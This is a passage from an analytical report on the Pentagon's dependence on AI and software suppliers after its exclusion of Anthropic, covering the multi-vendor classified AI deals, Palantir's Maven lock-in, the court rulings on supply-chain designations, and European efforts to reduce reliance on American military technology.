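Sankar and Michael both had reasons to describe the change as a success. "No operational impact" might also mean only that no mission failed, even if staff spent many more hours on the same work.

Kahn also pointed out that people who had used Claude for months knew which answers to check, and that after a switch they might keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Suppose Claude made 20 errors in 1,000 summaries and experienced users caught 15, leaving five. A better model might make only 15 errors in as many summaries, but if users caught just five at first, 10 would remain. The military would get worse results from the better model until its staff learned to catch its mistakes.

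### Eight suppliers on the same platform

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to provide AI on its classified networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreements covered "lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Pentagon promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*).

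The agreements should make it much easier to drop a model developer. If several models already have approval for a classified network, the Pentagon can move work between them without waiting for a new supplier to pass security checks. This could remove most of the $5 million approval cost in the illustrative table. It would also make a threat to drop a developer more believable. The Pentagon had no ready substitute on those networks when its negotiations with Anthropic failed, and it now has several.

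The eight companies provide fewer than eight separate alternatives to Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle matter mainly as cloud providers, and some of them sell access to other developers' models. Open-weight models are a different kind of backup. Sankar said the Pentagon was using one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, which it could in principle keep running if Nvidia ended the relationship.

Adding models also does not help an officer who cannot get into the platform. Suppose, using invented figures, that each model is unavailable 10 per cent of the time and the platform 2 per cent of the time, and that the failures are independent. With one model, the officer lacks a working system 11.8 per cent of the time. With three, this falls to 2.1 per cent, because all three would rarely fail at once, and with eight it is still about 2 per cent. Whatever the figures, adding models cannot bring the total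 below the platform's own failure rate.

Palantir also benefits from a wider choice of models. Stan reports Sankar as saying that being able to choose and switch models has driven the company's commercial growth. If the new models make Maven more useful, staff will build more workflows on it. At the earlier price of $100,000 each, another 200 workflows would add $20 million to the cost of leaving. Spread over five years, that would let Palantir charge an extra $4 million a year before a buyer had reason to switch.

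Sankar said that users who build AI applications choose their own models. But Palantir still has to connect each model to Maven. It has little commercial reason to exclude a popular model, though it might take longer to connect one from a developer that also sold a competing platform. The Pentagon's agreement with that developer would not give officials the right to change Palantir's code. Rules for modular design, which require parts from different suppliers to fit together, could reduce the risk of such delays.

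Palantir does not control all military access to language models, because staff can use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI portal for unclassified work, without going through Maven. The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and on 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

But the GenAI.mil portal cannot yet replace a command platform. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed this to being unable to build agents on the portal, connect its models to other software or use them inside an email inbox, rather than to the models themselves. The Pentagon was teaching some sailors to build agents in July, so these limits may not have applied to everyone. Palantir has already built many of the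 equivalent connections for Maven, and the Pentagon would need its own before moving Maven's work to GenAI.mil.

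## Legal powers over an unwilling supplier

The Pentagon needed Anthropic's cooperation even while it was removing Claude. On 27 February, Hegseth declared the company a risk to national security and said in the same post that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A government in this position might prefer to compel the supplier to cooperate, or to take the technology and pay for it. US law gives the government several powers over private firms, but most of them are better suited to removing a product than to obtaining one.

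| Power | What the government can get | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | An end to its own contract | The model, and a say over contractors that use it |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Removal of the product from its systems and from contractors' work on them | The model |
| Defense Production Act | Priority delivery of what the firm already sells | Probably a product the firm has never made |
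| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Use of patented or copyrighted work without permission, with payment later | Files that the owner keeps secret |
| Export controls | A halt to transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | The model |

### Ending a contract

Ordinary federal contracts contain a "termination for convenience" clause, which lets the government stop the work at any time without alleging that the supplier breached the contract. Suppose the Pentagon signs a three-year software contract worth $60 million and ends it after one year. It pays the $20 million it owes for that year and perhaps $2 million for the supplier's reasonable costs of winding down the work, but nothing for the profit the supplier expected in the other two years.

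This clause removes, at a modest price, most of the difficulty that Hart and colleagues saw in dismissing a private army. An other transaction agreement includes such a right only if the parties write it in.

The Pentagon could have dropped Claude by winding down its contract in the ordinary way. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasts that option with the rarely used statute the Pentagon chose instead. The government's lawyers answered that ending its own contract would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. This is a real difficulty, since many officers used Claude through Palantir's platform.

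Judge Lin replied that the Pentagon had not given this reason when it acted, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred. But the rule she cited makes an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products, which might cover an ordinary Claude subscription. The Pentagon would probably have had to tell its main contractors, one contract at a time, to leave Claude out.

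### The two supply-chain statutes

Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that foreign suppliers could hide malicious code in military systems. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
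| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the exclusion covers | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that the statute covers |
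| Findings in writing | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Main safeguard | Notice to Congress, with a discussion of the alternatives | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which may come later if the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

An exclusion under either law is only a prohibition. It gives the Pentagon no copy of the weights, no right to alter them and no engineers who know how to retrain them. Here it left the Pentagon with less than before, because officials had to remove Claude from classified networks where it was already running.

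Neither law lets the secretary control a contractor's unrelated business. If a company sells boots to the Army and uses Claude for payroll, section 3252 doesn't apply to the payroll program because it isn't part of a national security system. Hegseth's post nevertheless barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have included the boot maker. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority for this, but he never withdrew the order.

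### The California rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The California case challenged the government's use of section 3252 against the company, Hegseth's order to contractors and Trump's order to all federal agencies. On 26 March Judge Lin suspended all three while the case continued. She wrote that nothing in the statute supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to an excerpt in the post *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and hire other developers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

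In her final decision on 27 August, Judge Lin held that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because the law is about covert acts and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. In her view, a vendor does not become a potential adversary when it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures. The regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Emil Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic. Michael finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

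She also found that the government had violated the Constitution in two ways. It had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it without warning or a chance to reply. In a reply, the company could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic could shut down a deployed model. The government had also retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government publicly punished the company the day after Amodei's public refusal.

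The retaliation finding is harder to assess than the procedural ones. The government argued that it would have excluded Anthropic over the contract term even if Amodei had kept quiet. Judge Lin answered that the government now claimed to fear secret changes to the model regardless of what the contract said, so signing would not have prevented the exclusion. But on 24 February Hegseth had threatened to exclude Anthropic if it did not sign. This suggests that the contract term mattered a great deal, although the press had already been covering the dispute for weeks by then.

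Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal the rest.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Under section 4713, Anthropic's other lawsuit went straight to the appeals court in Washington. On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a war. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

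At the hearing on 19 May, Henderson called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as saying of Claude, "This is a fundamental black box". Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* that the government made the same argument in California, where its lawyers said AI models were too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware. The argument would apply to every language model the Pentagon uses, so it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only one developer, and the majority needed a reason specific to Anthropic.

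Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. The majority relied on Claude's built-in refusals and on the parties' disagreement over whether the contract allowed a use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon was therefore uncertain whether Claude would work when needed. The New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

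The legal argument depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic said the statute was about hostile governments and other bad actors. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Motive is irrelevant under these definitions, and the judges asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

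The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had met the requirements of due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and then letting it respond. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had received Hegseth's letter on 4 March but the full determination only on 19 March. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported regulating AI.

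Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute, which she thought Congress had written to deal with "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. She accused the majority of using a "sterilized definition", under which a contractor becomes a certain source of manipulation as soon as it can enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

A mapping program that stops working when installed on more computers than the licence allows would illustrate her concern. The supplier has designed the program to deny a function, and has said so in the contract. On the majority's reading, that supplier could be a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the majority was willing to defer to the Pentagon's judgement on national security.

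Both readings have some support in the text. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" suggest that Congress had enemies in mind, and "otherwise manipulate" ends the same list. But Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and used "any person" where the older law has "adversary". Because of these differences, each court could be right about its own statute.

Judge Lin and the majority cannot so easily both be right about the Constitution, because they considered largely the same memo and the same few days. Judge Lin saw no urgency that justified acting without notice, and Michael's 4 March email that the parties were "very close" to a deal supports her view. The majority's account of the motive fits Hegseth's ultimatum better. Hegseth and Trump attacked both the company's terms and its politics in their posts, so a judge could find evidence of either motive there.

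### The rehearing petition and the current position

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. Its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's.

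The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction, and courts rarely grant such petitions. Agreeing to rehear the case would not necessarily lift the exclusion, which the judges have never suspended.

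Under section 4713, the Pentagon may for now keep Claude out of its information systems and out of contractors' work on them. Judge Lin's decision removed the exclusion under section 3252, the ban across other agencies, and the order restricting contractors' private business with Anthropic. Anthropic can therefore sell to a civilian agency or to a company that makes boots for the military, but it cannot supply a model for a Pentagon command platform, even as a subcontractor.

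### Could the Pentagon compel supply?

Judge Lin thought that Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, contradicted the claim that Anthropic was dangerous. A government can reasonably consider a product essential and its supplier unreliable, as is usual in a hold-up. But it would be odd to force a company to train its next model while suspecting the company of planning to poison that model.

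Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require firms to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. The Pentagon routinely uses these "rated orders" for weapons and parts. If an AI company were using all 10,000 of its chips for commercial work and received a rated order that needed 1,000 of them, it would have to serve the Pentagon first, and the Act would protect it from claims by the customers it delayed.

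The Commerce Department's regulations let a firm reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided it treats other customers the same way. The Pentagon could have asked Anthropic for three different things, and these exceptions affect each differently.

- **More of the existing model under the existing terms.** The Act fits this well, because Anthropic already sold Claude Gov and the Pentagon would only be moving to the front of the queue.
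- **The same model without the two limits.** The government could say that it was ordering an identical product, since the limits were purely contractual and removing them needed no engineering. Anthropic could answer that it had never sold any model without a usage policy, so the policy was one of its regular terms.
- **A model retrained to refuse less.** This looks most like a new product. Anthropic would have to choose training data, run the training and test the result, and it could say that it did not supply such a model. The government might reply that adapting models for agencies was already part of Anthropic's business.

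The executive can amend the regulations, and the Act itself is broader than they are. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary. In March 2020 Trump used the Act to order General Motors, a carmaker, to accept contracts for ventilators. This is some evidence that the government can demand a product outside a firm's usual business. But General Motors was already preparing to make ventilators with a partner, so no court had to decide whether the order was valid.

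Even a valid order might produce a poor model. An inspector can check whether a ventilator delivers the right amount of air, but an order to train a model that "refuses less" leaves hundreds of choices to engineers who may object to the work, and the Act cannot stop them from resigning. A company could also comply slowly, or remove only the refusals that officials had noticed. The maximum criminal penalty for wilful disobedience is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but executives would take the prison term and a court order seriously.

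Compelled retraining would also raise a free-speech question. FIRE and its co-signatories argued that Claude's safeguards are protected expression, and an order to remove them would test that argument. The Pentagon never issued such an order, so how far the Act applies to AI models remains unsettled.

### Using a supplier's work without permission

A government that cannot compel a firm to work may still be able to use what the firm has already made. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a company can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" if the government uses its patent or copyright without permission, but it cannot get a court order to stop the use. The law also protects contractors who act for the government with its consent.

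The power works well for many patented products because inventors must publish an invention to patent it. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government considered buying generic versions of the antibiotic Cipro, which Bayer still had under patent but other manufacturers knew how to make. Bayer soon agreed to cut its price to the government from about $1.77 to 95 cents a pill, and the government never had to use section 1498.

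Language models are different because the valuable part, the weights, is a secret file. If a developer held a patent on a training method, Section 1498 would let the Pentagon use the method, but the Pentagon would still need the data, chips and engineers to train its own model. The law does not require the owner to hand anything over. It also covers only patents and copyrights, not trade secrets, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights produced by automated training.

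The power could be more useful when the Pentagon already has a copy of the model. In *Bitmanagement Software v. United States*, a German company sued because the Navy had put its 3D graphics program on more than 400,000 computers without buying enough licences. The company won, but the court awarded it only about $154,000 because few people had used the program. A government that held model weights might likewise run extra copies and let a judge decide the price years later.

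The same reasoning could apply to a forbidden use. If the Pentagon had ignored Anthropic's two limits and the company had found out, it might have sued for infringement or breach of contract, and would probably have received money rather than an order to stop. The contractual limits were therefore weaker than they appeared, provided the Pentagon was willing to pay. But section 1498 would not have helped the Pentagon remove a refusal trained into the weights, decrypt a protected file or obtain the next version. When the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, it also gave up the copies it might have used under this power.

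The government has no clear general power to seize secret model weights. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. A conscription law still in force lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces, but a court would have to decide whether model weights qualify. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government would also have to pay for any it took, possibly a great deal for a leading model.

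### The June 2026 export-control order

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare reported this in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

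Export controls restrict sending technology abroad and can also restrict sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that sells a model online would have trouble identifying every foreign user, which may explain how an export rule could also cut off American customers' access to the model.

An executive order that same month had called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its two best products for almost three weeks may not consider a government request voluntary.

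This power affects a supplier much more than losing a Pentagon contract would, because it reaches all of the supplier's customers. In Feaver's terms, it makes punishment more severe without making the supplier's conduct any easier to observe. It also gives the armed forces nothing they can use, and withdrawing a commercial model could hurt agencies and contractors that depend on it.

### Whether coercion deters suppliers

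Anthropic's supporters argue that the government will lose suppliers if it punishes companies for refusing its terms. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic warns the appeals ruling exposes US firms to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. A company might then accept terms it considers unsafe, or decide not to deal with the Pentagon at all.

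The scope of the punishment makes a large difference. Let *R* be the profit a firm expects from the Pentagon, *q* the chance that a disagreement ends in exclusion, and *L* what the firm would lose. A firm that cares only about money should sell if

*R > q × L*

In a hypothetical case, a firm expects $50 million in profit from selling to the Pentagon and thinks the chance of exclusion is 5 per cent. If exclusion affects only Pentagon systems and costs the firm $200 million, the expected loss is $10 million, so the firm should sell. If the Pentagon also forces every contractor to stop dealing with the firm, the loss might be $3 billion. The expected loss would then be $150 million, so the firm should not sell.

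Anthropic's experience shows why a broad threat is so costly. More than 100 business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". These are the company's own figures, and it had an interest in showing harm.

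The government pointed to Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. The growth is still relevant to the narrower exclusion under section 4713, which remained in force throughout. Anthropic seems to have grown despite losing Pentagon work, although it might have grown faster without the exclusion.

Direct evidence also counts against the prediction that suppliers will leave. Two months after the exclusion, eight companies agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic itself gave government partners access to Mythos, its new model, and discussed further cooperation with the White House in April. Most of the eight companies are very large and can afford lawyers and survive a lost contract, so their decisions may not predict what smaller companies will do.

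The effect on bargaining may be more serious than the effect on sales. Technology trade associations told Judge Lin that their members feared similar treatment without "findings or process". A group of 38 people who work in AI said the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. If a supplier believes raising a concern could mark it as hostile, it may keep quiet about a weakness in its model. Negotiations would then be easier for the Pentagon, but it would know less about the model and might discover the weakness only during an operation.

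Thayer, who objects to vendors reserving control over lawful military uses, accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business. The government replies more broadly that the military's need for reliable tools outweighs one firm's losses, and that companies willing to accept all lawful uses have nothing to fear. The appeals majority's distinction between refusing a term and criticising the government supports that reply.

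This is a reasonable case for removing a supplier, but it doesn't justify penalising its business with other customers. Companies will also find it hard to rely on the distinction between refusal and criticism. At the July hearing in California, Judge Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

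## Governments that depend on foreign suppliers

The US government could exclude Anthropic and restrict its exports because the company is American. A foreign government that buys from Anthropic doesn't have these powers. It can stop buying, or sue for breach of contract and perhaps win money. It also faces the risk that the supplier's home government will restrict a product the supplier is willing to sell, as the export-control order of June 2026 did.

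In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to a system for sharing commercial satellite images. Maxar, the American company that ran the system, disabled the Ukrainian accounts even though it had no dispute of its own with Ukraine.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm has a 2 per cent chance each year of withdrawing a service, and its government has a separate 3 per cent chance of forcing it to. Over ten years, a buyer exposed to both risks has a 40 per cent chance of losing the service at least once, compared with 18 per cent for a buyer exposed only to the firm's own decision.

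### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO completed its purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System on 25 March 2025, for the command that runs the alliance's military operations. In *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, the alliance's technology agency, NCIA (2025), said the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement and was one of the fastest in NATO's history. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Its announcement also did not include terms on where the data would be kept, who could see them or how the alliance could leave the contract.

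Janes, a defence publisher, has since reported that NATO installed the software at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands. This suggests that much of the data stays on NATO sites, but backups and support records could be elsewhere. A NATO vice admiral told Janes that the alliance needed to be careful about "pouring data in and pulling data out".

European governments became more worried in October 2026, when Ukraine reported new limits on Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, though the explanations conflict. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's European business, responded that "there are no kill switches" and that neither Palantir nor the US government could switch Maven off (Gray, 2026, *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*).

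Mosley's claim is plausible for software that runs on the customer's own machines, and it resembles what the California court found about Claude Gov. But he was selling the product, and NATO has published no contract or test that would confirm his claim. He also did not mention expiring licences or withheld updates there, and either could make the system less useful without anyone switching it off.

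Mosley said customers decide whether Palantir employees help run the system, and that many manage without them. Any employees involved would be security-cleared citizens of the country concerned. This answers part of an objection from the head of Germany's cyber command, who called it "inconceivable" for a private firm's staff to have access to the national military database. It is less clear how the citizenship rule would apply to NATO, which has 32 member countries. In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), NATO's Joint Warfare Centre described the software as "developed, delivered and implemented" by Palantir, so the alliance may have had little practice at running it alone.

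NATO has one protection against a US decision to disable its Maven system. Its top commander is always an American officer, so the shutdown would also damage an American general's headquarters. A country that bought its own copy could not count on this protection.

### Britain's agreement with Palantir

In September 2025 Britain and Palantir signed a partnership under which the company would invest up to £1.5 billion in the country. The two sides would also look for military work worth up to £750 million over five years. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* includes a promise that defence data "remains sovereign" but does not define the term. "Sovereign" could mean that the data stay in Britain, that Britain owns them, or that no foreigner can read them.

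The difference matters because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities use legal orders to demand data that an American company controls, even if the servers are abroad. In 2025 an executive of Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without France's consent. Palantir may have nothing readable to hand over if Britain runs the software on its own servers and holds the only encryption keys. Keeping the data in London gives much less protection if Palantir hosts it.

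The UK Ministry of Defence then gave Palantir a £240.6 million agreement without competition, running from April 2026 to March 2029. In a public notice, *UK5* (2025), it explained that only Palantir could license the underlying architecture. Another supplier would have to rebuild that architecture, get new security approvals and retrain staff. The ministry also expected a change of supplier to disrupt planning and make it harder to work with NATO and other allies.

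These are the same costs that protect Palantir's position at the Pentagon. British officials had a reason to emphasise them, because they had to justify skipping a competition, and the notice gave no figure for them. But if the explanation is accurate, it will probably apply even more strongly in 2029, after staff have built three more years of work on the platform. Alliances add to the problem, because each ally that adopts Palantir's software gives the next one another reason to buy it. Goussac and Boulanin list interoperability requirements among the factors that shape national purchases.

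The UK Ministry of Defence will review Palantir's performance every three months. The measures in its *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) cover the platform's availability, response times, programme deadlines and social commitments such as creating jobs. None tests whether Britain could export its data and workflows to another firm's system.

The contract may contain exit terms or limits on access by Palantir's staff, but the ministry had not published it by 12 November 2026. Amin (2026) reports in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that publication was then more than six months past the legal deadline. An official blamed an "admin error", and the ministry promised a redacted copy "imminently".

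Palantir has also advised the ministry on how to buy software. *Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) describes a Palantir-led review that recommended relaxing scrutiny of new deals and expanding existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. A supplier may well know which rules cause pointless delay, but it also benefits if its customer compares fewer alternatives.

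### The Swiss army's assessment

*Wie hartnäckig Palantir die Schweiz umwarb* (Fichter, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) uses internal documents to explain why Palantir's years of approaches to Swiss authorities and the army failed. An army report warned of "a possibility that sensitive data could be accessed" by the US government and its intelligence services, according to TechRepublic's *UK Urged to Review Palantir Contracts*.

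The Swiss defence department later described that wording as a "precautionary risk assessment". A Palantir spokesperson told the Morning Star, a British newspaper, that there was "no basis" for the claim. The army had said a leak was possible, not that one had happened, so the denial doesn't settle the matter. Even if Palantir is keeping every customer's data private today, it could still receive an American legal order next year.

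The army didn't buy the software, so it secured no terms on data location, access or exit. Its assessment is evidence of what worried a cautious buyer, but it cannot show whether a well-written contract and Swiss-run servers would have been enough to address those worries.

The Swiss armed forces have some AI of their own. Sommer and Ballerstedt (2026), in *The Swiss Armed Forces and armasuisse*, describe NJÖRD, a tool that government specialists built for the forces. It reduced work that had taken several days to a few minutes. But NJÖRD is a single tool, and building it was a much smaller undertaking than building a command platform.

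### The F-35 and the "kill switch"

Switzerland accepted more dependence on a foreign supplier for its fighter jets and is buying American F-35s. After the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, European politicians and newspapers asked whether it could also disable F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office said the aircraft had no kill switch, and Belgian and Swiss defence officials also rejected the idea.

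Nobody has published evidence that the F-35 has a remote off-switch. Foreign buyers cannot fully rule one out, because the United States has kept control of the aircraft's source code. In 2009 an American official said that even the countries helping to develop the F-35 would not get the code. Buyers therefore have good reason to worry even if no switch exists.

The F-35 needs mission data files, which help its sensors recognise radars and missiles in a particular region. American laboratories, mainly at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, produce these files, and some partner countries have staff there. The aircraft would still fly without new files, but the pilot might not get a correct warning if an enemy changed the signal of an air-defence radar.

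Foreign air forces that fly the F-35 also rely on American companies for software updates and on a shared international supply of parts. GAO found that the US government owns the spare parts until they are installed. If a country had 36 F-35s and each month two more needed a part it could not get, after six months it would have only 24 it could fly. Rasmus Jarlov, a Danish politician who had helped to choose the F-35, said in 2025 that he regretted the choice because the United States could ground the aircraft by withholding parts.

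A buyer might not know this was happening. Parts shortages already keep many American F-35s out of action, so a foreign air force waiting for a part would have trouble telling whether the delay was due to political pressure or the usual shortages.

The buying government would have little legal recourse either. Switzerland is buying its aircraft through the US government's Foreign Military Sales programme. Under the programme's standard terms, the United States can suspend or cancel undelivered items when its national interest requires it, and disputes go to consultations rather than an international tribunal. In 2025 Switzerland learned that the United States did not accept what the Swiss had understood to be a fixed price. The expected extra cost was $650 million to $1.3 billion, and Switzerland had to negotiate.

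Israel gained more freedom by negotiating the right to add its own electronics and software to its F-35s, but it still needs American parts. In February 2026 a Dutch junior defence minister, Gijs Tuinman, suggested that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. He didn't explain how, and an owner who did so would still need replacement engine parts from the supplier.

### European alternatives

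France has gone furthest in trying to replace American military AI with its own. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral AI, a Paris developer, on French-controlled machines. The ministry can use French law if it has a dispute with Mistral, and no foreign government can simply order Mistral to stop supplying it.

Mistral is also helping to build Arcadia, a French command platform. According to The Middle East Observer's *Europe Tests AI Alternative to Palantir's Battlefield System* (2026), its partners include Airbus, Safran and Thales, and France took the system to a NATO exercise in Poland in June. In July, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as its starting point, according to Stanciuc's *France and Germany pledge to build a European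 rival* (2026).

France expects a version that troops can use in the field by mid-2027, about two years after NATO began using Maven. The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a Reuters story from November 2026, cites officials who say Europe has no system with Palantir's scale and operational experience. Germany has left Palantir off its shortlist. A person familiar with the German plans said the remaining options could provide about 80 per cent of what the military needs within a year.

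That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which functions are missing. If a headquarters needs 50 functions and the new system has 40, staff could probably manage if the missing ten only produce automatic reports. They would find it much harder if one of the ten shares targets with allies during an attack.

The German defence company Helsing offers another alternative, its Clarity software, which runs hundreds of AI agents on customers' own servers, according to Stanciuc's *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* (2026). Helsing says it could supply a first version to Germany's brigade in Lithuania within months, according to InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026). The Netherlands, which already uses some Palantir software, wants a European replacement within two years. Its arms procurement minister, Derk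 Boswijk, said Europe's knowledge is plentiful but "very fragmented". If each country pays for its own platform, they will all pay for the same basic functions.

Poland made the opposite choice and signed a contract for Palantir's Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the deal is worth $300 million and will bring the company's software into every branch of the Polish armed forces. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology, according to *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty* (Oren, 2026). Karp has an obvious commercial interest, but a country that thinks it may have to fight soon can reasonably prefer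 a system that works now.

Choosing a European platform over Maven is like buying insurance. Suppose the European platform costs €50 million a year more, including the value of the work it does less well, and losing Maven in a crisis would cost €2 billion. The European platform is worth buying if the chance of losing Maven is above 2.5 per cent a year. Governments can estimate the extra price fairly well, but they can only guess at the chance of a cut-off.

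A state can also download an open-weight model and run it on national machines. Neither the developer nor its government can recall the files. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, whose terms prohibited military use. However, open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the state still has to build its own command platform around the model.

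Even if the weights are free, a government must pay for the servers and engineers to run the model. Twenty servers at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $8 million, and 15 engineers at $200,000 each would add $3 million a year. These costs are a small part of a defence budget, though a small country may have more trouble recruiting the engineers than paying them.

Training a leading model takes far more chips than running one, so European countries have reason to share the cost. The European Commission's April 2025 plan for AI "gigafactories" called for €20 billion of investment in up to five centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. That is roughly €4 billion per centre, too much for many defence ministries to spend alone. But countries that shared a centre would depend on one another for access to it. If five armed forces each wanted 30,000 chips during the same crisis, one centre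 could not serve them all, and the governments would need to have agreed beforehand whose work came first.

All of these options still rely on American hardware. France chose the American firm Hewlett Packard and the French firm Orange to build its supercomputer for classified military AI. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Poland and Switzerland. It withdrew the rule in May, before the limits took effect.

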